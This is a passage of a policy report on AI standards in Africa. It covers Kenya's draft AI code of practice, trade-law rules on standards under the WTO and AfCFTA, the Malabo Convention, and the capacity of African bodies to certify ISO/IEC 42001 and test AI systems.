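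Fourteen organisations sat on the committee, with the Bureau as secretariat. They included two universities, the airports authority, the national library service, the Office of the President, several technology firms and a sugar company. The list contains no bank, hospital or data protection regulator, and the committee would have benefited from a member who approves loans or treats patients. The World Bank describes global technology firms joining national standards bodies, but there is no sign of that here, since the list includes no large foreign AI developer.

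#### Where the text comes from

The foreword credits three ISO/IEC documents, the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the EU's AI Act. The first sentence of the scope closely follows the scope of ISO/IEC 42001. The three topics listed after that sentence match those of ISO/IEC TR 24028, an international report on trustworthy AI that the foreword does not mention.

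Yilma and Mutung'u's objection to borrowed AI laws therefore partly applies to this code too. The damage would be smaller, because an organisation can ignore a voluntary recommendation that does not suit it. Still, giving the code a Kenyan standard number does not adapt its content to Kenya, and the committee could have spent its time on the local tests that the international texts lack.

The draft does borrow one useful idea, which is to include the "community" among the people an AI system concerns, meaning those it affects even though they neither buy nor use it, such as family members and neighbours. The market trader whom a bank turns down because of its model would fit here more easily than in ETSI's list of roles.

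#### What it recommends

The draft breaks trustworthiness into characteristics such as robustness, reliability, resilience and controllability. For each, it gives a definition, measures to take and records to keep.

For robustness, an organisation should test the system on a wide range of tasks before launch, have people attack it to find weaknesses, assess risks such as data poisoning, and compare its performance with recognised benchmarks. It should then record the design, data sources, results and cases where the model failed. For reliability, it should use diverse and representative data. The lender in Nairobi would have to ask its foreign supplier whether the model's training data included market traders, and the supplier might be unwilling to disclose this.

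The advice on controllability is that the organisation should determine who can control whose AI system when several parties are involved. For the lender, this means deciding in advance whether it or the supplier can switch off a faulty update.

Other recommendations are too vague to check. One is that an organisation should "create ways to ensure AI systems understand and follow human values", which leading AI laboratories cannot yet do reliably. The part on robustness includes no benchmark or pass mark and does not mention languages, so a company could follow it by testing only in English.

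The public draft also contains editing errors. The list of records for robustness repeats two entries, and the numbering of definitions jumps from 3.1 to 3.7. The records for resilience include tools for checking digital documents for fraud, which seem to belong under another subject. Such errors are normal in a draft, and later versions may have corrected them.

#### A standard still in draft

The Kenya Bureau of Standards circulated the draft for comment from 8 April to 13 June 2024. Its *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024) warns readers not to use the draft as a Kenya Standard. Kenya also notified the World Trade Organization, which gave foreign governments a chance to comment. TBT WTO Indonesia's *G/TBT/N/KEN/1604* records the objective as "quality requirements".

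In January 2025 officials, academics, companies and civil society groups spent four days in Nairobi working through the comments. The British government paid for the workshop, and KICTANet, a Kenyan digital policy group, supported it. According to Musumba's *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence*, the Bureau planned to publish the final code in the gazette as KS 3007:2025 in March or April 2025.

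The October 2025 notice does not include the code. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a law firm's guide written after Kenya launched its national AI strategy in March 2025, describes the code as neither final nor gazetted. Kenya may have declared the code since, but there was no clear sign that it had by 6 December 2026.

The delay is hard to explain from the outside. Kenya's catalogue is open to new subjects, since the October 2025 notice includes a code of practice for fitness instructors and hygiene requirements for tattooing. The committee may have rewritten the draft after the workshop, or the ministry may have wanted it to match the national AI strategy. The draft cites the EU's AI Act as of March 2024, so the longer it is delayed, the more updating it will need.

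### South Africa's policy and draft standard

South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's Draft national AI policy*, calls this a turning point for organisations that develop or rely on AI. The draft does not bind them, and it is unclear whether the government has since replaced, revised or dropped it.

In September 2026, people were still debating how strictly South Africa should regulate AI. Van Rooyen (2026), in *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa*, describes a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis in favour of enforceable AI rules grounded in the constitution, rather than voluntary principles. A light-touch government could encourage companies to follow technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, while a stricter one could write parts of them into law.

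South Africa's standards work does not depend on which AI policy the country adopts. A draft standard for AI terminology went out for comment in December 2025 and could become a national standard. This would be a modest step, since agreed definitions do not make a system safer, but later standards and contracts could refer to them.

### The national picture

The table sets out what is known about the five national bodies as of 6 December 2026.

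| Country | AI text | Status | Origin and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | ISO/IEC 8183, on data for AI | Kenya Standard since July 2024 | International text, apparently unchanged |
| Kenya | ISO/IEC TS 25058, on evaluating AI quality | Kenya Standard since July 2024 | International text, apparently unchanged |
| Kenya | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management | Cited as a Kenya Standard in the draft code; adoption unconfirmed | International text |
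| Kenya | KS 3007, code of practice for AI | Public draft in April 2024, workshop in January 2025; no sign of final publication | Technical Committee 94, drawing on ISO/IEC, US and EU texts |
| South Africa | AI terminology | Draft national standard, out for comment in December 2025 | Committee and any changes unclear |
| Rwanda, Nigeria, Egypt | None confirmed | Unclear | – |

The three countries in the last row may still have adopted AI standards, because national bodies often adopt international standards in long lists that attract no press coverage. Kenya, for example, put its two AI texts in the same notice as texts on fertilisers, rubber gloves and fireworks. Smaller countries may also be further along than their size suggests. Eswatini's standards authority launched a centre for AI safety and standards in October 2026, as allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*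 (2026) reports.

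## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

If Kenya adopts ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, Kenyan companies can ignore it. Adoption only adds the text to the national catalogue, and even the East African Community's six-month rule binds only governments. A company has to comply once a law, a licence or a contract requires it to.

### Laws, licences and contracts

A legislature can cite a standard in a law. If the law cites a dated edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, everyone knows which text applies, but parliament has to amend the law when the standard changes. If the law cites whatever edition is current, an ISO committee can change national obligations without a vote in parliament, which some constitutions may not permit. A law can also set a goal and accept compliance with the standard as one way of meeting it, as in the World Bank's sulphate example. This last form looks best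 for AI because it leaves room for better methods.

A regulator that already licenses banks or clinics can often move faster by adding a standard to its licence conditions. Government buyers can require a standard in their tenders, as the AU's strategy proposes, and private buyers can require one in their contracts.

A standard can also gain legal force when the law doesn't mention it. If a law requires "reasonable care", a judge may ask whether a company followed the published standard for its field.

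| Route | Who has to comply | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in a law | Everyone the law covers | Fines, or a ban on sale |
| Licence condition | Licensed firms | The licence |
| Public procurement | Suppliers to the government | The contract |
| Private contract | The supplier that signed | Damages, or the contract |
| General duty of care | Everyone under the duty | Damages, if a court uses the standard as its yardstick |

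Trade agreements work differently because they bind states. They seldom require companies to follow a standard, but they limit what governments may demand of foreign suppliers and favour some standards over others.

### What the World Trade Organization requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, including machines that contain AI. A government writing a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard "as a basis", unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, such as national security or human health or safety.

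Governments that follow international standards get some protection. If a regulation pursues one of the listed objectives and accords with the relevant international standard, other states must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise.

When a government departs from an international standard, the country that complains must show that the standard is effective and appropriate for that government's objectives. The WTO's Appellate Body settled this in 2002, in a case Peru brought against the European Union. The EU let only one species of tinned fish carry the name "sardines", while an international food standard let others use it with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru won because it showed that the standard met both conditions.

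A state that departs from an international AI standard does not carry the initial burden of proof, but it must respond once another state makes a good case against it. In practice, it should be able to show which harm it wants to prevent, why the standard does not prevent that harm, and why a less restrictive rule would not work. It must also treat foreign and domestic products alike.

Suppose Kenya, to protect patients, required any medical device with a built-in chatbot to pass a safety test in Kiswahili. Since ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score in any language, Kenya would have a good argument that the international standard was not enough. It might not even need the exception, since a rule can arguably be based on an international standard and still add to it.

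Even a government that banned foreign AI from power stations for security reasons would face questions about whether the ban was discriminatory or unnecessary, although the WTO's separate exception for essential security interests gives states more latitude. In an emergency, a government can skip the usual advance notice and inform other members immediately afterwards. This could help if attackers started exploiting a flaw in a widely used model.

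The WTO agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000, WTO members agreed on principles for deciding which ones qualify, including that a body should be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. Trade agreements outside Africa also rely on the WTO rules. For example, the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade* affirms both countries' rights and obligations under the WTO agreement.

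ISO and IEC texts should qualify easily. ETSI's security standard is more doubtful, because European bodies approved it. ARSO's membership is limited to Africa, so a text it wrote from scratch would probably not qualify. An African state that made such a text compulsory could still defend it on the merits, but without the presumption. This is another reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and put local tests in separate documents, so that a successful challenge to one test would leave the rest in force.

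Under the agreement, developing countries are not expected to base their rules on international standards that are unsuited to their development, financial and trade needs. A small state could perhaps use this provision to excuse start-ups from expensive paperwork, but it would be a poor argument for a rule stricter than the international one.

All of this concerns goods. The WTO's agreement on services has looser rules on technical standards, which apply mainly in sectors that a country has agreed to open.

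### The AfCFTA's annex on technical barriers

Annex 6 of the African Continental Free Trade Area agreement applies the WTO's approach to trade between African states. It covers standards, technical regulations, conformity assessment, accreditation and metrology, according to PTB's *African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA)*. The African Union's *AfCFTA Annex 6 Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022) names ISO, the IEC and the WTO agreement in its definitions.

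The annex mostly calls for cooperation on international standards. States are to promote the adoption of international and African standards, and to encourage the use of international ones as a basis for technical regulations. A state could meet the duty to "promote" by holding a workshop, so the WTO agreement still imposes the firmer duty.

Mutual recognition is also mostly a goal. The annex encourages states to accept each other's test results and certificates, but does not make a Rwandan certificate valid in Kenya. Skosana reports in *Accreditation at the Heart of AfCFTA* that ARSO's June 2025 assembly included a session on the progress of Annex 6. Mpho Phaloane, vice-chair of the continental accreditation body AFRAC, spoke there of a "pathway" to an Africa-wide arrangement, while national practices still varied. In 2026 TradeMark Africa, which works to make African trade easier, was still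 calling for political commitment to deepen mutual recognition.

A state seeking an exception can rely on the WTO's legitimate objectives and on the AfCFTA's exceptions for goods, which include protecting human life, human health and essential security. It must not use these grounds to discriminate arbitrarily or to hide protectionism.

These rules already bind a large majority of African states. The AfCFTA agreement took effect on 30 May 2019, and allAfrica's *Somalia Formally Joins AfCFTA to Drive Continental Trade Growth* (2026) reports that Somalia became the 50th country to ratify it in September 2026. But the annex is part of the AfCFTA Secretariat's *Protocol on Trade in Goods* (2024), so it covers an X-ray machine that contains AI but probably not a foreign online service that analyses uploaded X-rays.

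### The Digital Trade Protocol

The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* would close much of that gap. It covers digitally enabled trade in goods and services, and a footnote leaves open whether a digital product is a good or a service. If it conflicts with another AfCFTA protocol, the other protocol prevails on matters it specifically governs.

AU leaders adopted the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol on 18 February 2024 and its eight annexes a year later. The protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd country ratifies it. Ratifications of the main AfCFTA agreement, such as Somalia's, do not count towards the 22. *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* (Chitongo, 2026) found that on 5 December 2026 the AU's public treaty register gave no date of entry into force for the protocol and no list of ratifications.

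Nobody seems to have published a reliable count elsewhere. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) listed faster ratification first in July, which suggests that too few states had ratified the protocol for it to take effect. Once the protocol is in force, states have five years to align their laws with it. Even if it took effect in early 2027, some national laws might not match it until 2032.

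#### Emerging technologies

In African trade law, the annex on emerging technologies in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025) comes closest to requiring states to have AI standards. Under the annex, which mentions AI by name, states "shall adopt or maintain technical standards and regulations" so that companies use emerging technologies safely, responsibly and ethically in digital trade.

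When they do so, they must "take into consideration regional, continental, and international standards". This is weaker than the WTO requirement to use international standards "as a basis". A government could consider ISO/IEC 42001, decide that it was too vague, and write different rules, as long as those rules were free of arbitrary discrimination and no more restrictive than necessary. The annex also calls for a risk-based approach, or another relevant one, and for regular updates.

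States must harmonise their AI standards too, but the annex does not specify which text to harmonise on, who should write it, or by when. States should try to consult "standardisation bodies", but the annex does not name ARSO. Member states may also develop joint regulations and guidelines, which could cite an African Standard if ARSO produced one for AI.

It is also unclear whether the required "technical standards" have to be mandatory. The annex on digital identities defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory, but that definition applies only to that annex. The annex on emerging technologies doesn't define the term. It lists a separate task for governments, to "promote the development of voluntary standards", which could mean that the other standards are mandatory. A state that only added ISO/IEC 42001 to its catalogue might claim to have met at least half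 of the duty.

The annex would also make some bans harder. A state may not shut a company from another member state out of digital trade solely because the company uses AI. Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in healthcare, which would probably have to rely on an exception for legitimate policy aims, including public safety and health. A state that invoked the exception would have to explain why a narrower measure, such as testing each product on local patients, would not be enough.

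#### Source code

A government checking an AI system may want to see its source code. Under the protocol, a state may not demand source code from a company from another member state as a condition of selling or using its software. A regulator or court can still demand it for a specific investigation, inspection or audit. The annex on source code adds public interest reasons for demanding it, including health, safety, critical infrastructure and the prevention of unjustified discrimination.

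A regulator that uses this power must protect the code from leaks and show that it can manage cybersecurity incidents, or it loses access. It must also tell the company its decision within three months of receiving the code. These safeguards are sensible, but they could shut out the small regulators that most need help with foreign software.

The definitions fit modern AI poorly. The annex defines source code as instructions "written by a programmer", typically in a form that people can read. But a large model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers that a computer sets during training. On a plain reading, the weights are not source code, so the ban would not stop a state from demanding them, and the annex would give a regulator no power to obtain them. A tester who received only the code might learn little about how a chatbot answers a patient in Hausa.

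#### Online safety and cybersecurity

The annex on online safety mainly concerns content and conduct on digital platforms. States must require platforms to act against illegal content, protect children and publish their rules. The definition of child abuse material includes computer-generated images, so it would cover deepfakes of child abuse. States must harmonise their laws "taking into account international, continental, and regional standards and practices", but the annex does not require anyone to test an AI model before release. It may not cover a chatbot that only answers questions, although a shopping site with a chatbot is clearly a platform.

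The protocol's article on cybersecurity may matter more for AI security. It requires states to make enterprises "use best practices" to protect against risks, detect incidents and recover from them. A court or regulator deciding what best practice means for an AI system could turn to ISO/IEC 27090 or ETSI's standard. Either text could then gain some legal weight without any legislature choosing it.

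### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention is the AU's treaty on cyber security, personal data protection and electronic transactions. The AU adopted it in 2014 from a 2011 draft, years before chatbots became common. It requires states to criminalise various cyber activities, set up data protection authorities and ensure that organisations handle data securely, as Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention* describes.

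Several of these duties bear on AI security. Someone who breaks into a server and copies a model's files has gained unauthorised access to a computer system, which states must criminalise. Someone who corrupts a hospital's training data may commit the offence of fraudulently entering or altering data. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the attacker may be a customer typing into a public chatbot.

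The convention also calls on states to require technology vendors to have independent experts assess their products for vulnerabilities, and to tell consumers about any flaws found. This is probably its most useful provision for standards, because it does not specify how to assess products, and a state could use ETSI's requirements to fill that gap.

On safety, the data protection chapter restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. This rule could cover a lender that lets a model refuse loans without any human review, but it doesn't require the model to be accurate.

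The Malabo Convention needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Mauritania supplied the last in May 2023, and Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) gave 8 June as the likely date of entry into force. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*, Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified it. By October 2025, only 16 of the AU's 55 members had done so, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Kenya was still facing calls to join in September 2026, according to Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026).

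Chatham House partly blames the treaty's structure. The treaty covers three subjects together, while African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection. A government that likes two of the parts but objects to the third may delay ratifying the whole treaty.

Africa's treaties are also limited by their age. Whitehead (2026) argues in *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime* that the harder problem is that they predate AI. This criticism is fair where the harm is new, as with prompt injection, but weaker for fraud, which is a crime whether or not the fraudster used AI to write the message.

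The table compares the four instruments.

| Instrument | Status | States bound | What it requires on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on technical barriers | In force since 1995 | All WTO members | Use international standards as a basis for technical regulations on goods |
| AfCFTA Annex 6 | In force since May 2019 | 50 ratifications by September 2026 | Promote international and African standards for goods |
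| Digital Trade Protocol and annexes | No sign of entry into force by 5 December 2026 | None yet, as far as is known; 22 ratifications needed | Adopt AI standards and consider international ones |
| Malabo Convention | In force since June 2023 | 16 ratifications by October 2025 | Assess technology products for vulnerabilities, by no named method |

### A certificate for hospital AI

Suppose Kenya's health ministry required every company that sells AI to hospitals to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and two firms wanted to sell software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The first is a large American company with a certificate, and the second is a start-up in Kigali without one.

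If the rule covers only public hospitals, Kenya has a lot of freedom. The Digital Trade Protocol excludes government procurement, and the WTO's agreement on technical barriers excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases. Those specifications fall under a separate procurement agreement, which most African states have not joined. The start-up's best hope would be Kenya's own procurement law. The ministry could put the rule in its next tender without waiting for parliament.

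Kenya would have to reach private hospitals through a law or their licences, which would make the rule a market regulation. The WTO agreement and Annex 6 could apply if the software came inside an X-ray machine. If it ran on a server in Kigali, the Digital Trade Protocol would fit better, provided it was in force and both countries had ratified it. Only states can use the protocol's dispute procedure, so Rwanda's government would have to take up the start-up's complaint.

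Kenya could reply that it had chosen an international standard, which would help its case but not settle it. The WTO agreement covers products and how they are made, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, so Rwanda could dispute whether the presumption applies. The standard also lets each organisation decide whether to seek outside certification. Kenya would have made certification compulsory, so it would have to explain why a company's own declaration was not enough.

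Kenya's explanation would be easy to believe for software that screens for tuberculosis, but less convincing for software that books appointments. A rule limited to clinical uses would be easier to defend and would cost small suppliers less.

The rule would be most vulnerable if Kenya accepted only certificates from Kenyan certifiers. That would look like protectionism, even if the reason was that officials did not know which certifiers in Kigali to trust. Accepting certificates from any certifier with recognised accreditation would remove most of the problem.

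The medical case for the rule is weaker than the legal one. Suppose the ministry tried both products on X-rays from 100 Kenyan patients with confirmed tuberculosis. The American product detected 80 cases and the start-up's detected 95, with equal numbers of false alarms. The rule would make hospitals buy the American product, even though it missed 20 patients and the start-up's missed five. The certificate would show that the American company had a system for managing its AI, but the standard doesn't set a minimum number of cases the product must detect.

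The certificate is still useful, because a test result applies only to the version the ministry tested. If the start-up updates its model a month later, the new version might find only 70 cases. A working management system should require the start-up to repeat its checks before release.

A better rule would require both a passing test result and a certificate. The ministry could require every product to find at least 90 of the 100 cases. Suppliers that pass would then have 18 months to get certified. Hospitals could sign contracts that require the certificate to cover the product they are buying, require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and let the hospital cancel if the product fails a retest. Under this rule, the start-up could begin selling at once, and the American company would have to improve its product first.

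## Who can test and certify AI systems in Africa

If Kenya's health ministry required tuberculosis software to pass an accuracy test and its suppliers to meet ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, it would need a laboratory to run each product on X-rays and count the cases it missed, and a certifier to audit each supplier. African laboratories and certifiers routinely do this kind of work for food, building materials and medical samples, but they have barely started doing it for AI. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the accreditation bodies of South Africa, Kenya or Egypt accredited anyone to certify AI management systems.

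### What an audit and a test can show

An auditor reads an organisation's policies, risk assessments and logs, interviews its staff, and checks that they do what the documents describe. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), written for Canada's standards council, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 requires policy, roles and risk controls but does not assess individual tools. At the lender in Nairobi, the auditor would look for the results of the test on salaried borrowers and traders, and for evidence that the head of credit acted on them, but would not normally repeat the test.

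For this reason, each certificate has to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the lender could not print "certified safe AI" on its app. But when the British accreditor UKAS announced its first accreditation for AI management systems, it described ISO/IEC 42001 as "ensuring that systems are safe", which a customer could easily take to mean that somebody had tested the systems.

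A test gives direct but limited evidence of how a system behaves. Suppose a laboratory puts 500 Kiswahili questions, drawn at random from real use, to the lender's chatbot, and reviewers judge every answer safe. By a common statistical rule, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 500, or 0.6%. A million answers could still include up to 6,000 unsafe ones. The laboratory also learns little about how the chatbot responds to attackers, who do not pick their questions at random.

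There is no settled way to certify an AI system itself. In its October 2024 resolutions, ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024) planned a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write ISO/IEC 42007, which would give guidance on certification schemes for AI systems. A laboratory can already seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and ILAC's *Extension of Recognition of AFRAC MLA* (2022) confirms that African accreditation of these laboratories is recognized internationally. But the accreditor would want to see a sound test method, and there is no agreed method for testing Kiswahili chatbots.

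### Who may audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). India's accreditation board reproduces many of its clauses in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form for certifiers that apply for accreditation. Each auditor needs:

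- education or professional training at university level;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work on AI;
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- supervised experience from the past five years, amounting to at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

The people who review audit reports and handle appeals have to meet the same criteria, so one good auditor is not enough. Together, an audit team's members must understand machine learning, bias and the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, and be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. If the lender's model wrongly refused thousands of traders, the team should be able to work out whether the lender missed the risk, skipped a test or ignored a warning. The competence clauses do not require anyone on the team to speak the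 languages of the system's users.

Audit team leaders are likely to be the scarcest staff. A leader must have taken part in at least three audits under someone who has already conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and a country's first certifier will have no such person. Audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can count instead for up to two years after the year this requirement was published, which seems to mean until the end of 2027. African certifiers that already audit information security therefore have about a year in which starting AI certification is fairly easy.

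After that they would need outside help. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from outsourcing their ISO/IEC 42001 work to another firm, but hiring an individual auditor on contract does not count as outsourcing under the general rules. The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) could bring in an experienced auditor from Delhi for its first few audits and have Kenyan trainees work alongside the auditor.

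Certifiers must also stay independent. They may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out those clients' internal audits. They can teach public courses if they give only generic information. This could be difficult in a small market, where the few people who know AI governance well may already make their living advising companies.

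Before an audit, the client has to tell the certifier what information it cannot show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it needs that information for an adequate audit, the audit cannot go ahead. The lender in Nairobi may never have seen its supplier's code. A certifier would probably accept the supplier's documentation and the lender's own tests, because the audit covers how the lender manages the model, not the model itself, but another certifier might refuse.

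### From a Kenyan certificate to a foreign buyer

A foreign buyer who has never heard of a Kenyan certifier can still rely on its accreditation. The Kenya Accreditation Service (KENAS) accredits certifiers, and its head calls it the "checker of checkers" (The Standard, 2024). According to IAF (2025), KENAS spent 129 person-days assessing the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) as a product certifier, with a team that included a professor, engineers and scientists. That assessment covered offices across Kenya, so assessing an AI certification programme run from one office should take far less time, but KENAS would have to find assessors who know both AI and auditing.

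The buyer must also trust KENAS, and the African Accreditation Cooperation (AFRAC) gives the buyer a reason to. Accreditation bodies launched AFRAC in Cairo in September 2010 because importing countries wanted more confidence in African certifiers, according to an AFRAC presentation. Its members evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations. This arrangement is part of a worldwide one, so a buyer in Frankfurt can treat a certificate from a KENAS-accredited body as equivalent to one from a German-accredited body.

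On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the worldwide accreditation arrangement from the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC. IAF (2026) promised that existing accreditations would keep their recognition and that regional groups such as AFRAC would continue.

Recognition covers particular standards, so an accreditor recognised for quality management does not automatically gain recognition for AI. According to IAF (2025), AFRAC had recognition in 2024 for certifying management systems, products and people. IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that AFRAC, KENAS and the South African National Accreditation System (SANAS) gained recognition for ISO/IEC 27001 in the year to October 2025, some twenty years after the standard first appeared. Recognition for ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, should take much less time because accreditors can build on their information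 security programmes.

None of the six regional groups, including AFRAC, gained an extension for AI in those resolutions. But AFRAC's Asia-Pacific counterpart now lists AI management systems among its fields (APAC, 2026).

An African accreditor can gain recognition in a field before AFRAC does. IAF's *EGAC (Egyptian Accreditation Council)* dates Egypt's recognition for information security to November 2023, before AFRAC had its own. Egypt presumably gained it through the European arrangement, in which it also takes part. An African accreditor could try the same route for AI.

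The table lists five African accreditation bodies as of 6 December 2026. Eight countries share the West African Accreditation System (SOAC) as their accreditor, according to UNIDO's *International Recognition* (2022).

| Accreditation body | Area | Nearest existing recognition | Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANAS | South Africa | Information security, in the year to October 2025 | No public sign |
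| KENAS | Kenya | Information security, in the year to October 2025 | No public sign |
| EGAC | Egypt | Information security, November 2023 | No public sign |
| NiNAS | Nigeria | Quality, environment, food safety and workplace safety, in the year to October 2025 | Unclear |
| SOAC | Eight West African countries | Joined AFRAC's arrangement in May 2022 | Unclear |

SANAS must also serve other fields. In *International recognition supports African exports* (Haripersad, 2026), its head of accreditation, Mpho Phaloane, said that medical laboratories had driven the strongest growth in demand, and that SANAS must identify and train experts for each emerging field. Phaloane also said that AI-driven systems need to be validated for accuracy when they produce results. Such validation matters for a laboratory that reads blood samples with AI, but it is a different service from accrediting bodies that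 certify AI management. A KENAS delegation attended an AI workshop in Bangkok, which also seems to have dealt mainly with how AI changes testing and certification work.

Some African certifiers are close to being able to certify AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001. The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) can already certify information security management under accreditation from KENAS, the national accreditor (KENAS, *Empowering Quality, Trade, and Digital Security*). The South African Bureau of Standards (SABS) is accredited by SANAS and by the Dutch accreditor RvA (SABS, *Certification & Audit*). The Dutch accreditation could be useful, since RvA already accredits the British company BSI to certify to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI advertised its Dutch and British accreditations in a statement from Johannesburg (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025).

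So if the lender in Nairobi wanted an accredited certificate today, it would probably have to pay an international firm with European accreditation. African rules could entrench this reliance. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) suggests that regulators accept certificates only where the certifier's accreditor has signed its arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". This is sensible advice for quality management, but for AI it would exclude certificates from a KENAS-accredited certifier until KENAS's recognition covered ISO/IEC 42001. A ministry could instead accept KENAS accreditation alone for two or three years, with somewhat less assurance that KENAS's assessors were judging the new field correctly.

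### The Eswatini centre

The Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and AICE Africa, an organisation that works on AI governance and skills, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica, ESWASA provides leadership, knowledge of standards and national coordination, while AICE Africa provides AI expertise, technical work, programme development and training. The AU's strategy also calls for a centre of excellence, but there is no sign that the AU has given the Mbabane centre that role.

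The centre is starting with ESWASA's own operations. It is developing EswasaOne, an AI platform that would help people find information on standards through a chat interface and would handle parts of ESWASA's certification, inspection and management work. The centre would later train outsiders, provide services to industry and cooperate regionally.

This is a reasonable way for a standards body to learn. Its staff would find out how hard it is to write an impact assessment or log a chatbot's mistakes before judging other organisations' work. But building a chatbot for a standards catalogue is quite different from testing a medical model, and it could take up most of a small team's time.

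The testing laboratory is still a proposal. It would assess AI systems against recognised international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which would mostly help the laboratory decide which risks to test for. Neither standard contains a test for a laboratory to run on a model, so the laboratory would have to write its own tests for siSwati or borrow them from researchers.

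The partners will only "explore" certification, which allAfrica reports depends on validated assessment methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. ESWASA could not meet the accreditation condition by itself, since it would need to find an accreditor with an AI programme.

The centre's plan to help companies adopt AI could also restrict which companies ESWASA can certify. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems. If a related organisation has advised a company, the certifier usually waits two years before certifying it. For example, if AICE Africa helped a bank in Mbabane set up its AI controls in 2027, ESWASA might be unable to certify the bank until 2029. The partners could avoid this by deciding early which of them will advise companies and which companies that partner will not advise.

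They plan to hold an AI Safety and Standards Summit in Mbabane in July 2027.

### The African Hub in Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is a research group launched on 28 September 2025 by the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund it through their AI for Development programme (AI4D, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). The hub's three-year plan covers research, training and influence on policy (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025). Its partners include Masakhane, a network that works on African languages.

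The Hub defines AI safety and AI security separately, whereas the AU's strategy does not distinguish between them. Rachel Adams, one of the Hub's leaders, was also a lead drafter of the AU strategy, so the Hub's clearer wording may appear in later AU texts.

Its main research so far concerns harm to women and girls. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes "learning circles" in which researchers and community organisations build a classification and registers of such harms. A standards committee could use these registers to decide what a test should cover. For example, if women in several countries reported that chatbots gave abusers advice on tracking a partner's phone, a safety test could include prompts asking for such advice in each local language.

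The Center also published *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* before the Hub's grant, so the paper is better counted as the Hub's starting point than as one of its results. The Hub does not appear to have published a test that a laboratory could use or offered any certification.

Jonathan Shock, the Hub's other leader, argues that AI systems from elsewhere often work poorly in Africa because African data is so diverse, and that tools built to handle this diversity may be more robust worldwide. The trials in African languages fit his first claim, but the second is a hypothesis, which the Hub could test by trying African-built tools in Asia or Latin America.

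If the Hub started evaluating models, it would need rules on independence. Governments fund the Hub, but the Center lists Google and Meta among its research partners, and a laboratory would want to test both companies' models. The Hub could disclose the partnerships and let someone without such ties decide what to publish.

### Kenya and the network of safety institutes

Kenya has the most direct link to government testing abroad. It was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which a group of governments launched in November 2024. Kenya had no established institute of its own at the time, and it is unclear whether it has set one up since. Kenyan testers also took part in the joint government exercise in ten languages.

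This gave Kenya practice in running the same test as other governments and comparing the results, experience that neither Mbabane nor Cape Town has shown publicly. But the network does not certify anything, and an exercise on two older models is not a permanent testing service. KENAS and KEBS would be natural partners for the Kenyan testers, since KEBS is already accredited to run proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same sample to see whether their results agree. KEBS could run such a test using a batch of chatbot answers as the sample.

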